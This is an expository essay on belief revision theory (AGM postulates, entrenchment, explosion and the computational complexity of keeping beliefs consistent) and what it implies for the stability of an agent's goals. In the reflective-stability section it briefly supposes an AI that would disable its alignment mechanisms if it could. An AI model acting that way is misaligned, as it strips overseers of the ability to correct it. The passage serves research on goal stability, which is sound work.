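# Whether Capable Agents Must Tolerate Inconsistent Beliefs, and What Follows for the Stability of Their Goals

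## Inconsistent beliefs, stable goals and the standard theory of belief revision

Belief revision is the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that conflicts with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces the subject to two groups of researchers. Computer scientists needed databases and reasoning programs that could incorporate corrections, and philosophers, among them Isaac Levi in the 1970s, were asking what makes a change of mind rational. In *On the logic of theory change* (1985), Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out the formal theory that is still the core of the field, known as AGM theory after their initials.

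AGM theory describes an agent whose beliefs are consistent at the start and consistent again after every change. Real agents may fall short of that. There is an argument that capable ones must, and that the failure could spread from what they believe to what they want:

1. A capable agent holds a great many beliefs, these bear on one another, and the agent keeps learning.
2. Keeping such a body of beliefs consistent is intractable: under standard assumptions, no method does it in every case within a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.
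3. So an agent with limited time and memory will hold beliefs that contradict one another.
4. An agent works out what to pursue, and how, partly from what it believes, so contradictions among its beliefs may unsettle its goals.
5. So a capable agent may fail to keep its goals stable as it learns, reasons and changes itself.

The second premise comes from complexity theory. Almeida and Casals (2026) report in their survey, *From Doyle to AGM*, that AGM revision is intractable in the worst case. The other steps depend on words like "contradict" and "stable", which have several meanings that are easy to confuse.

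### Consistency, closure and explosion

Take a delivery robot with three beliefs: the door is unlocked, the ramp is clear, and if the door is unlocked and the ramp is clear then the route is usable. The building's staff then inform it that the route is not usable. Write u for "the door is unlocked", r for "the ramp is clear" and s for "the route is usable". The robot starts with u, r and (u ∧ r) → s, and it learns ¬s. (The sign ∧ stands for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not".)

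A set of sentences is consistent if all of them can be true together. The robot's four sentences are inconsistent, but any three of them are consistent, so a robot that compared the message with its stored beliefs one or two at a time would find no inconsistency.

Logicians write Cn(A) for the consequences of a set of sentences A, which are all the sentences that follow from it. Every member of A belongs to Cn(A), adding sentences to A never removes a consequence, and taking the consequences of Cn(A) yields nothing new. A set is logically closed if it contains all its consequences, so that A = Cn(A). Closed sets are infinite, because even a single sentence has endless consequences. For example, "the door is unlocked" implies "the door is unlocked or the battery is full", "the door is unlocked or it is Tuesday", and so on.

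They become useless once a contradiction gets in. In classical logic any sentence q whatever follows from p and ¬p, in three lines:

1. p and ¬p. (The agent believes both.)
2. p ∨ q. (From p: if p is true, so is "p or q", whatever q may be.)
3. q. (From p ∨ q and ¬p: at least one of p and q is true, and it isn't p.)

In classical logic, a contradiction entails every sentence, a property called explosion. A robot that believes both that the door is unlocked and that it is not can derive that its battery is full, and by the same steps that its battery is empty. Most of the standard alternatives to classical logic are also explosive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996). Logicians call a logic paraconsistent if it is not explosive.

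Whether explosion harms an agent depends on what "believes" means. An agent believes a sentence explicitly if it has stored the sentence, and implicitly if the sentence only follows from what it has stored. Before the message arrives, the robot explicitly believes that the ramp is clear. It believes only implicitly that the route is usable, until it draws that conclusion and stores it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Levi in saying that people are committed to all the consequences of their beliefs, although they rarely live up to the commitment. On that reading, an agent with contradictory beliefs is committed to every sentence, but it may go for years without deriving anything absurd because it never works through the three lines above.

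Two formal objects match the two kinds of belief. A belief set is closed, meaning it contains everything that follows from it. A belief base is the finite list of sentences an agent actually stores, from which it may derive others. Different bases can generate the same belief set but lead to different beliefs once the agent learns something new. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob agree that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy (p) and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it (q). Abe has stored p and q as separate beliefs, while Bob has stored p and "p if and only if q". Their belief sets are identical. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still believes that Ms Smith will vote for it, but Bob concludes that she won't.

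### Unnoticed, contained and accepted contradictions

An agent tolerates an inconsistency if it goes on reasoning and acting while holding contradictory beliefs, whether or not it knows they conflict.

The robot might add ¬s to its list and never consider the four sentences together. Its beliefs would then be inconsistent without its knowing. It may plan one errand from the message and another from the older beliefs, and it will notice the conflict only if some task requires all four sentences at once.

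Or it might notice the contradiction and decide to carry on. It could mark the four sentences as suspect, keep them out of any plan that matters, and wait for a technician to look at the door. It could also reason with a paraconsistent logic, so that the conflict over the route yields no conclusions about the battery. Either way, it limits the contradiction's effects, but it still believes that at least one of the sentences is false and doesn't know which.

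An agent that accepts a contradiction as true takes a much stronger view. It believes that the route is both usable and not usable, and that this inconsistency needs no repair. Philosophers call the view that some contradictions are true dialetheism. The usual candidates are sentences such as "this sentence is false", and hardly anyone claims that there are true contradictions about ordinary things such as ramps and doors. Using a paraconsistent logic does not commit anyone to dialetheism, and an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* distinguishes the two for that reason.

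Inconsistent beliefs are also different from incoherent credences, which often appear beside them. Credences are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and they are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Lin, in *Belief Revision Theory*, contrasts "Ann is 95% confident that it will rain tomorrow" with "Ann believes that it will rain tomorrow". Confidence comes in degrees, whereas Ann either has the belief or lacks it. An agent with credence 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain is incoherent, since the two should add up to 1. But it need not believe outright either that it will rain or that it won't, so it need not hold contradictory beliefs.

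The other failing concerns preferences. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has cyclic preferences. No single ranking fits them, so decision theorists would call its values incoherent. Yet everything it believes about the three drinks may be true. Anyone who argues that contradictory beliefs lead to incoherent credences, or that incoherent credences lead to cyclic preferences, has to show how.

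The argument's conclusion about goals needs a similar distinction. An agent's goals are stable if it keeps pursuing the same ends as it learns, reasons and changes itself. The agent is reflectively stable if, on examining its own beliefs, goals and decision rule, it would choose to keep them. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* gives a test for agents that can rewrite themselves. Such an agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build a successor that thinks similarly in that respect. An agent that wants only paperclips passes, because it would only try to build other paperclip maximizers. A satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected value clears a fixed threshold, fails. It would build another satisficer, but it might also approve of building a maximizer if it expected the results to clear the threshold.

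Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, use the term more narrowly, for the problem of designing alignment mechanisms that an AI would not disable if it could. An agent can have one kind of stability without the other. It might fully endorse its goals but lose them through a reasoning error, or it might keep goals that it would discard at once if it could.

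### The AGM postulates

AGM theory defines three ways to change a belief set K in response to a sentence p. Expansion, written K + p, adds p and everything that follows from K and p together, and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). If p conflicts with K, the result contains every sentence. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that p no longer follows from what is left. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it must to make the result consistent.

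The three founders did not prescribe one procedure for revision. They laid down conditions that any reasonable procedure should meet. There are six basic postulates and two supplementary ones, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation:

| Postulate | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The revised set contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent believes the new sentence. |
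| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent ends up with nothing beyond what its old beliefs and p jointly imply. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p does not conflict with the old beliefs, the agent adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is consistent | Only a self-contradictory input can produce an inconsistent result. |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect, whatever their wording. |
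| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q together yields nothing that the agent would not get by revising by p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q fits with the beliefs revised by p, then learning both together yields everything that revising by p and adding q would yield. |

(The sign ∅ stands for the empty set, so Cn(∅) contains the logical truths.)

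Success is the most controversial of the six basic postulates, because it obliges the agent to believe any new information it receives. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, their critique of the whole approach, imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. If she drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together, she will probably not give up her belief after one trial.

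Lin presents a case against Vacuity, although that postulate looks safer. In the case, adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, an agent believes that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. When she learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, she drops her beliefs about their nationalities but still believes that Satie was French. She then learns that Verdi and Satie were compatriots. This is consistent with her current beliefs, since for all she knows Verdi was French, so Vacuity requires her to keep believing that Satie was French. Yet it seems rational for her to drop that belief too, because she has learned only that the three shared a country. Lin leaves open the possibility that defenders of Vacuity can explain the case away.

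The postulates also allow an agent to discard more beliefs than it needs to, although Gärdenfors and his colleagues wanted it to change as little as possible. For example, they permit an operation that discards all of K whenever p conflicts with it, and keeps only p and what follows from p. A robot that revised its beliefs this way would no longer know where its charging station is after receiving the message about the route.

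### Remainders and entrenchment

The founders' construction, partial meet revision, gives finer control over which beliefs are given up. A remainder of K by p is a largest subset of K that does not imply p, so adding back any missing sentence of K would make it imply p. There are usually several remainders, and a selection function γ picks out the best of them. The contracted set contains the sentences that all the selected remainders share. In symbols, K ÷ p = ⋂γ(K ⊥ p), where K ⊥ p is the collection of remainders. Maxichoice contraction always selects exactly one remainder, and full meet contraction selects all of them. Both have implausible results, and partial meet contraction covers the range between them.

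To revise its beliefs K after learning p, the agent first withdraws ¬p and then adds p. This is the Levi identity, K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. An operation satisfies the six basic postulates exactly when it is a partial meet revision. Such an operation also satisfies the two supplementary postulates exactly when γ can be taken to select remainders by a transitive ranking.

For the robot, p is ¬s, so it must first stop being committed to s. Applied to the three sentences in its belief base, the construction gives three remainders, and each leads to a different view of the building once the robot adds ¬s:

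- Keep u and r, and drop the conditional. The door is unlocked and the ramp is clear, yet the route is not usable, so the rule about the route was wrong.
- Keep u and the conditional, and drop r. The door is unlocked, so the ramp must be blocked.
- Keep r and the conditional, and drop u. The ramp is clear, so the door must be locked.

Logic alone does not favour any of these. If γ selects the two that keep the conditional, they share only the conditional, and the robot concludes that the door is locked or the ramp is blocked, but not which. If γ selects all three, they share nothing, and the robot keeps only the message.

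The same construction gives an odd result when applied to the robot's closed belief set. That set contains "the door is unlocked if and only if the ramp is clear" simply because the robot believes both halves. One remainder keeps this derived sentence and the conditional but gives up both u and r. When ¬s is added, the robot concludes that the door is locked and the ramp is blocked, although nobody told it this and nothing suggests it. This is one practical reason to work with belief bases, where merely derived sentences are not kept once the beliefs that support them are given up.

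To choose among the repairs, the robot must rank its beliefs. Gärdenfors proposed ranking them by entrenchment, with the agent giving up the most entrenched beliefs last. He suggested that beliefs with more explanatory power or informational value should be more entrenched, so the agent would generally give up a single observation before a law of nature. The ordering must be transitive. If p implies q, then q is at least as entrenched as p, since the agent cannot give up q and keep p. A conjunction is at least as entrenched as one of its two parts. If the belief set is consistent, the sentences the agent does not believe rank lowest. Only logical truths can rank highest.

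Suppose the conditional describes the layout of the building and is highly entrenched. The robot's camera has just seen the ramp, so r is the next most entrenched. The robot last checked the door yesterday, so u is the least entrenched of the three. The robot believes s only because it derived s from these three beliefs, which makes s exactly as entrenched as u. Gärdenfors's rule for contracting by s keeps a belief q if s is strictly less entrenched than "s or q". Since "s or r" follows from r, it is at least as entrenched as r, which is more entrenched than s. The rule therefore keeps r, and it keeps the conditional for the same reason. The robot must give up u, because r, the conditional and u together imply s. It then adds ¬s, infers that the door is locked, and goes to check the door.

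Entrenchment-based contraction and partial meet contraction by a transitive ranking are two descriptions of the same family of operations. Neither supplies the ordering. The robot's list of sentences does not record that the camera's view of the ramp is fresher than yesterday's look at the door. A central complaint of Friedman and Halpern is that a belief set alone does not determine what the agent gives up, because two agents with the same beliefs may hold them with different strengths. Learning can also change those strengths without changing the beliefs. An agent who trusts q more than p will drop p on discovering that one of them is false, but if she had received fresh confirmation of p just beforehand, she might have dropped q. The original theory yields a new belief set after each revision but no new ordering, so it is not enough for an agent that keeps learning.

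### What AGM theory presupposes

The agent in AGM theory has no limits on inference. Its beliefs form a logically closed set, which is infinite, and operations on infinite sets can take infinite resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats logical closure as an idealisation that simplifies the mathematics. Lin adds that most belief revision theories are usually interpreted as claims about perfect rationality only. He thinks this choice is legitimate, but that somebody must eventually explain what a theory of perfect agents implies for ordinary ones. The reading in terms of commitments lets us apply the theory to limited agents, since even a forgetful robot has commitments. On this reading, the theory specifies what such a robot ought to end up with, but not how to get there.

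The theory's second presupposition is that the agent notices every conflict. Under the Levi identity, the robot must withdraw s before it adds ¬s. If its belief set is closed, s is already in the set, so the robot doesn't need to derive it. A robot that stores only three sentences has to derive s from them first. If it doesn't, it will see no reason to withdraw anything, and will add ¬s without noticing the contradiction.

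Belief bases at least make it possible to describe that situation. One robot might list the door as both locked and unlocked and the ramp as clear, while another lists the ramp as both clear and blocked and the door as unlocked. These robots have different problems, but if we close their lists under classical consequence, both become the set of all sentences, by explosion. The many inconsistent belief bases all generate this one inconsistent belief set.

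An agent can consolidate an inconsistent base, meaning restore its consistency, by giving up its more dispensable sentences until no contradiction follows. The robot with two contradictory sentences about the door can drop one of them and keep what it knows about the ramp. Belief sets have no plausible counterpart to consolidation, because an inconsistent set closed under logical consequence contains every sentence, so the agent can't tell from it which sentences caused the contradiction.

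Bases also let an agent add a new sentence before removing what conflicts with it. In external revision, the agent briefly believes both p and ¬p, then gives up ¬p. In semi-revision, it adds the new sentence and then gives up whatever is most dispensable, which may be the new sentence itself. These operations model an agent that finds its contradictions late more realistically than the Levi identity does, but they still assume that it finds them.

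In AGM theory, an agent whose belief set K is already inconsistent becomes consistent when it revises by any consistent sentence p. The Consistency postulate requires this because it places no condition on K, which may even be the whole language. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, describe this as letting the agent "escape" from an inconsistent state, and they regard it as a defect in the postulates. In their own model, an agent ranks the possible states of the world by plausibility and believes what holds in the most plausible ones. An agent with inconsistent beliefs finds every state completely implausible, so to escape it would need to find some of those states more plausible than others. Their model does not allow this, because the agent learns by discarding states that its observations exclude, and once no plausible state remains, further observations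 cannot bring one back.

They distinguish this from the ability to handle a series of conflicting observations (p, then ¬p, then p again), which they count as a strength of AGM theory. An agent can revise its beliefs after each observation without them ever becoming inconsistent.

A defender could reply that the ordering comes from somewhere other than the belief set. Gärdenfors's condition that disbelieved sentences lie at the bottom applies only to consistent sets, so his postulates allow an agent that believes everything to hold some sentences more firmly than others. But then all the information is in the ordering. Without such an ordering, the agent loses everything it knew when it escapes inconsistency. There is only one inconsistent belief set, so the outcome of a given revision operation depends only on p. The robot confused about its door and the robot confused about its ramp would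 end up with the same beliefs after revising by the same p.

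## The computational cost of keeping beliefs consistent

AGM theory assumes that an agent finds its contradictions. The robot with four sentences could do so by checking every combination of true and false for the basic claims they contain. There are three such claims (u, r and s), so there are eight combinations, and none of them makes all four sentences true. But each further basic claim doubles the number of combinations. With 30 claims there are over a billion, and with 300 there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe.

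To restore consistency, an agent has to detect that a message conflicts with its beliefs, choose which beliefs to give up, and write down what it believes afterwards. Each task takes a different amount of computation, and an agent can find one easy and another infeasible.

### Satisfiability and solver calls

A set of sentences is satisfiable if some assignment of "true" and "false" to its basic claims makes every sentence true. In propositional logic, whose sentences combine basic claims with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", a set is satisfiable exactly when it is consistent. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a set is satisfiable. It can also decide whether a sentence q follows from a set A, because q follows exactly when A together with ¬q is unsatisfiable.

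Computer scientists sort problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time, meaning within about n^k steps for inputs of size n and some fixed k. In *How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?*, Nebel (1996) illustrates why the growth rate matters by imagining computers a million times faster. In the same time as before, a program that takes n² steps could handle inputs a thousand times larger, but one that takes 2^n steps could handle inputs only 20 units larger.

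NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP because an assignment that makes all the sentences true proves that they are satisfiable. coNP is the class in which every "no" answer has such a proof. Deciding whether q follows from A is in coNP because an assignment that makes A true and q false proves that it does not. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete. Hardness and completeness are defined in the same way for the other classes.

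For problems beyond NP and coNP, one can count how often a program would have to call a SAT solver, pretending that each call takes a single step:

- For some problems a fixed number of calls is enough, however long the input. Three calls are enough for anything in the class coNP(3).
- For others the number grows with the logarithm of the input, so that a million sentences need about 20 calls. This class is Δ₂[O(log n)], which some authors write as Θ₂.
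- Δ₂ allows a polynomial number of calls, for instance one for each sentence.
- In Π₂, every "no" has a short proof, but checking the proof may itself take solver calls. Nobody knows how to solve the hardest of these problems with only polynomially many calls.

Δ₂ and Π₂ belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes in which algorithms at each level can call a solver for problems at the level below.

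All of these classes collapse into P if P = NP, so the claim that belief revision is intractable depends on a question that was still open in late November 2026. Basu and Sabin report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) that most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ. They add that a proof of P = NP might not supply a method fast enough to use.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) responded by raising his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. It had been 97% until the same two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case even when no clause has more than three parts. The refutation means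 that, for every constant c above zero, some method solves such cases with n basic claims in about 2^(cn) steps. Agents may therefore be able to handle larger worst cases than researchers used to think. But this bound still allows the number of steps to grow faster than any polynomial, so satisfiability remains intractable in the sense used here.

### Detecting a conflict

An agent can check whether a message conflicts with its whole belief base with one solver call on the two together. Nebel proved that belief revision as a whole is at least as hard as this check.

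He studies the problem of deciding whether a sentence q follows after an agent revises a base A by a message p. He also requires the agent's ranking of its beliefs to be of feasible size, meaning at most polynomial in the size of the base. An entrenchment ordering over a whole belief set is far too big because it has to rank every logically distinct sentence, and five basic claims are enough to form more than four billion of them.

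Any general method for revising beliefs can also be used to decide whether a propositional formula is satisfiable. Suppose an agent's only belief is a formula F, which could, for example, encode a Sudoku and be satisfiable exactly if the puzzle has a solution. The agent then receives a message that is a logical truth, such as "it is raining or it is not". If F is satisfiable, the message does not conflict with it, so the Vacuity postulate requires the agent to keep F. If F is unsatisfiable, the agent must give it up, because the Consistency postulate requires the revised beliefs to be consistent. The agent therefore still believes F after the revision exactly if F is satisfiable.

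A similar construction proves the other half of the result. Suppose the agent's only belief is F → g, where g is a basic claim that does not occur in F. This belief is always satisfiable, so the agent keeps it. It entails g exactly when F is true under every assignment, and deciding whether F is true under every assignment is coNP-complete. So any feasible revision scheme that meets the basic postulates is both NP-hard and coNP-hard, and it belongs to neither class unless NP = coNP, which complexity theorists doubt. Almeida and Casals therefore slightly understate the difficulty when they call AGM revision coNP-complete.

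The Sudoku argument involves an agent that may start with inconsistent beliefs and then escape from them. Friedman and Halpern regard it as a defect that the postulates allow this, but removing that feature would not make revision easy. Suppose an agent believes only g, which is consistent, and learns "¬g or F". If F is satisfiable, the message is compatible with g and the agent must keep g. If F is unsatisfiable, the message is equivalent to ¬g and the agent must give g up. To revise correctly, the agent therefore has to determine whether F is satisfiable.

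### Choosing what to give up

An agent that has found a conflict could discard all its old beliefs and keep the message. This is full meet revision of a belief set, which satisfies all eight AGM postulates. It needs at most three solver calls, because the agent doesn't have to choose which old beliefs to keep. Better schemes need more computation, and how much more depends mainly on how the agent ranks its beliefs.

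Linear revision requires a ranking of the base with no ties. The agent goes through its beliefs from most to least important, keeps each one that is consistent with the message and the beliefs already kept, and drops the others. It then makes one more solver call to check whether q follows from the message and the kept beliefs.

With the robot's beliefs ranked as in the previous section (the rule, then the ramp, then the door), it deals with the message about the route as follows:

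1. The rule is consistent with the message, so the robot keeps it.
2. The clear ramp is consistent with the message and the rule, so the robot keeps that too.
3. The unlocked door is inconsistent with the three sentences it now has, so the robot drops it.
4. A last call confirms that "the door is locked" follows from what is left.

Entrenchment gave the same answer. The robot made one solver call for each belief and one for the conclusion, and never had to compare alternative repairs.

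Cut revision takes less computation than linear revision but is cruder. The agent finds the point in the ranking at which its beliefs first clash with the message, and drops everything from there down. If the robot ranked "the battery is full" below its belief about the door, it would lose the battery belief too, although the battery has nothing to do with the conflict. The agent can find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range it searches, because if the top 500 beliefs clash with the message, so do the top 501. With a million beliefs, this takes about 20 tests. Linear revision can't use this shortcut, because whether the agent keeps its 500th belief depends on which of the first 499 it has kept.

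Without a strict ranking, the agent may face many equally good repairs. Full meet base revision treats all sentences in the base alike. It counts as a repair every part of the base that is consistent with the message and would become inconsistent with it if any other sentence from the base were added. The agent then believes whatever follows from every one of these repairs combined with the message. Prioritized revision does the same but allows levels of importance, and counts only the repairs that do best at the higher levels. The number of repairs can be enormous. In an example adapted from Nebel, a robot believes that both doors in each of 30 pairs are unlocked, then learns that exactly one door in each pair is unlocked. It can give up its belief about either door in each pair, so there are over a billion repairs.

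To show that q does not follow from the revised beliefs, it is enough to produce one repair from which q does not follow. Checking that this repair is consistent, and that no further sentence fits into it, takes roughly one solver call per sentence. This is why the problem belongs to Π₂. Nebel's survey gives these results for the main schemes:

| Scheme | What the agent keeps after a conflict | Any propositional sentences | Horn sentences only |
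|---|---|---|---|
| Full meet revision | The message alone | coNP(3)-complete | Polynomial |
| Cut base revision | Everything ranked above the clash | Δ₂[O(log n)]-complete | Polynomial: about n log n steps |
| Linear base revision | Each belief that fits with the higher-ranked ones it has kept | Δ₂-complete | Polynomial: about n² steps |
| Cardinality-maximizing base revision | What follows from all repairs that drop the fewest sentences | Δ₂[O(log n)]-complete | Δ₂[O(log n)]-complete |
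| Prioritized base revision | What follows from all the best-ranked repairs | Π₂-complete | coNP-complete |
| Full meet base revision | What follows from all repairs | Π₂-complete | coNP-complete |

An agent can reduce the computation that revision requires without violating any of the eight postulates. Linear and cut revision satisfy all eight, and every operation that does so is a linear revision of some suitably ranked base. Full meet and prioritized base revision are harder to compute but do not always satisfy the eighth postulate.

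The reduction in computation depends on the ranking being strict. Nebel shows that if each level of importance may contain even two sentences, prioritized revision is as hard as in the general case. An agent can avoid this by dropping a whole level whenever one sentence in it has to go, which amounts to linear revision, but then it loses beliefs it could have kept. It could also use a ranking it already has, such as the time at which it stored each sentence, with later entries taking precedence. That suits some databases but not the robot, because a careless remark this morning would outrank the building's floor plan. Almeida and Casals count the source of such rankings among the main obstacles to using AGM theory in practice, because the theory requires them but offers little guidance on how to get them from users or data.

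The table's last column concerns agents with a weaker language, which can express only Horn clauses. A clause is a set of basic claims or their negations joined by "or", and a Horn clause contains at most one claim without a negation. The robot's rule (u ∧ r) → s qualifies because it is equivalent to ¬u ∨ ¬r ∨ s. Plain facts also qualify, as do prohibitions such as "the door and the gate are not both open". A program can check whether Horn clauses are consistent by starting from the facts, applying every rule whose conditions it has derived, and repeating until nothing new appears. The clauses are inconsistent exactly if the derived claims violate a prohibition. This check takes linear time, and linear revision performs it at most once per sentence, which gives the n² in the table.

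An agent that stores its beliefs only as Horn clauses cannot directly record some kinds of uncertainty. For example, a robot that has narrowed a parcel's location down to two bays cannot directly store "The parcel is in bay A or bay B", because that sentence is not a Horn clause. The simpler language also does not always make consistency easier to maintain. If the agent must drop as few sentences as possible, the problem is in the same complexity class for Horn clauses as for propositional sentences in general.

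Keeping messages short does not make any of these base schemes easier to compute. An agent may already believe that if the alarm rings, a long list of consequences follows, so the three-word message "the alarm rings" has the effect of the whole list. By contrast, several schemes that compare possible states of the world instead of stored sentences take only polynomial time if the sentences are Horn and the message has a bounded length.

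### Writing down the result

After a linear or cut revision, the agent's new base consists of the message and some of its old sentences, so it is never much longer than the old base. The same is true of a policy that the computer scientist Marianne Winslett called "when in doubt, throw it out", under which the agent keeps a sentence only if every repair contains it.

Winslett's policy can lose information that every repair implies. Suppose a robot has stored two reports, "bay A is open and the ramp is clear" and "bay B is open and the ramp is clear". It then learns that the two bays are not both open. It can restore consistency by dropping either report, and both repairs imply that the ramp is clear, so full meet base revision keeps that belief. Winslett's policy drops both reports because neither is in every repair, so the robot no longer believes that the ramp is clear. Nebel shows that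 the policy leaves each of these schemes in the same complexity class, so the agent loses this information without saving any computation.

To preserve what all the repairs have in common, an agent may have to write a very long sentence of the form "either this repair, or that one, or …". Sometimes a shorter sentence is enough. In the example with 30 pairs of doors, the billion repairs agree on nothing beyond the message, so the message is the whole result. But Nebel reports a proof by Cadoli and colleagues that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level, the shortest base that captures the result of full meet base revision can be longer than any polynomial in the size of the old base and the message. This is a limit on length, so unlimited time to search for a shorter base would not help.

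An agent can sometimes avoid this by storing its old base and the message instead of the result. That saves memory, but the agent must then work out what follows from the revision again for every question.

### Repeated revision and nested suppositions

A learning agent revises its beliefs repeatedly. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob, whose work Nebel surveys, showed that full meet base revision is Π₂-complete for a single message. They then used conditionals to study repeated revision. Under a test dating back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, an agent should accept "if p were true, q would be" if and only if it would believe q after revising by p.

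The conditional "If the door were locked, then if the ramp were blocked, the robot would call for help" involves two revisions in a row. Eiter and Gottlob considered a variant in which the agent stores all the repairs and applies each new message to every one. Chains of this form are in the same complexity class as a single revision, because the agent can answer the question without writing out the intermediate sets of repairs.

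Evaluating a conditional becomes computationally harder when its supposition contains another conditional, as in "if it were the case that the robot would wait if the door were locked, then …". The agent then has to revise its beliefs by a claim about how it would revise them. If conditionals can be nested to any depth, the problem can become PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes the entire polynomial hierarchy.

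### Contractions that no program can compute

All these results concern propositional logic with a fixed set of basic claims, where an exhaustive search always finishes eventually. In first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists", no algorithm can decide for every set of sentences whether it is consistent.

Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024), in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, ask when a program can compute AGM contraction, the operation of giving up a belief. They call a logic finitary if it can express only finitely many sentences that differ in meaning. Propositional logic with finitely many basic claims is finitary, but linear temporal logic, which engineers use to specify how software should behave over time, is not. Even with the single basic claim "the robot is at its charger", linear temporal logic can express infinitely many different sentences, such as that the robot is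 there now, will be there in one step, will be there in two steps, and so on.

Klumpp and Ribeiro prove that, for a broad class of non-finitary logics, infinitely many contraction functions satisfy the AGM postulates but cannot be computed by any program. A counting argument makes the existence of such functions plausible. The basic postulates let an agent decide separately how to give up each of infinitely many beliefs, which typically allows uncountably many contraction functions, and there are only countably many programs. Their stronger finding is that, in the non-finitary case, uncomputable functions remain no matter how designers limit the belief states an agent can represent, which they often do to make reasoning easier.

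The theorem leaves open that some rational contractions in such a logic are computable. For linear temporal logic, Klumpp and Ribeiro construct an infinite family of computable contraction functions that satisfy all the postulates. They represent the agent's beliefs and preferences as automata, which are finite machines that accept or reject infinite timelines. The designer of an agent with an expressive language therefore has to consider computability when choosing a contraction function, because the AGM postulates alone do not guarantee it.

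### Tests with SAT solvers

Worst-case results may be a poor guide to the problems an agent actually meets. Nebel acknowledges that the line between polynomial and exponential time is a mathematical abstraction, useful only if the worst cases come up reasonably often. In 1996 he thought they did for most naturally occurring problems, and he described the general revision problem for propositional logic as apparently "hopelessly infeasible". SAT solvers have improved greatly since then, and many now handle industrial problems with very large numbers of claims.

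Schwind, Konieczny and colleagues tested such solvers on belief revision in *On Computational Aspects of Iterated Belief Change* (2020). Their agent stores its beliefs as a ranked list of formulas, with every possible state of the world satisfying exactly one of them. The first formula covers the most plausible states, and the agent believes whatever holds in all of them. When it learns p, it finds the first formula consistent with p and joins the two to form its new beliefs. The robot's first formula would describe states in which the door is unlocked, the ramp is clear and the route is usable. The message excludes these states, so the robot moves on to the second formula, which might describe states where only the door is different.

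The agent can find the right formula by binary search, as in cut revision, so it can decide whether q follows with a logarithmic number of solver calls. This holds for every revision operator that satisfies Darwiche and Pearl's version of the AGM postulates for repeated revision. The bound applies to one question after one message, when the agent's list is already up to date. Updating the list takes more calls. Schwind and colleagues cite an earlier result by Paolo Liberatore (1997) that, for many operators, working out the final effect of a whole sequence of messages is Δ₂-complete.

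An agent can reduce the number of solver calls further by giving up the Success postulate. Under what Schwind and colleagues call soft improvement, a message becomes a little more plausible each time it arrives, and the agent believes it only after enough repetitions. Three or five calls are enough, depending on the operator, however long the list is, because the agent does not have to search the list for the first formula consistent with the message. Soft improvement is also closer to what the scientist at the tower of Pisa would do, since she would want to see the two books land together more than once.

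Schwind and colleagues generated initial beliefs with 4,048 basic claims and 12,144 clauses of at most three parts each, then applied sequences of up to about 120 messages. Each message had 2,442 clauses about 814 of the claims in the "severe" condition, and 135 clauses about 45 of them in the "light" condition. They tested four revision operators and three soft improvement operators on 100 instances per setting, using the solver MiniSAT and stopping any run after 900 seconds. Zhuang and colleagues (2007) had tested an earlier system for repeated revision on only five basic claims.

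Neither the total time nor the length of the ranked list grew very quickly with the number of messages. The length could have been a serious problem, since some operators can double the number of formulas on the list with one message. But many of the new formulas were inconsistent, and the program deleted them. The rest became more specific, and so easier to test. Severe and light changes differed more in running time than in list length.

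These results show that revision can be practical beyond toy examples, but they are weaker evidence about the beliefs of a capable agent. The formulas were generated, not built from real knowledge. The generator groups claims into communities and mostly links claims within the same community, which imitates the structure of industrial problems. The communities in a message did not have to match those in the initial beliefs, whereas real news tends to concern things that the agent already connects. All the generated formulas had three clauses per claim. The hardest uniformly random formulas of this type have around 4.3 clauses per claim, so the inputs may have been relatively easy, although that figure may not apply to formulas with communities. Schwind and colleagues also plot median times, which do not show how long the slowest instances took or how many timed out.

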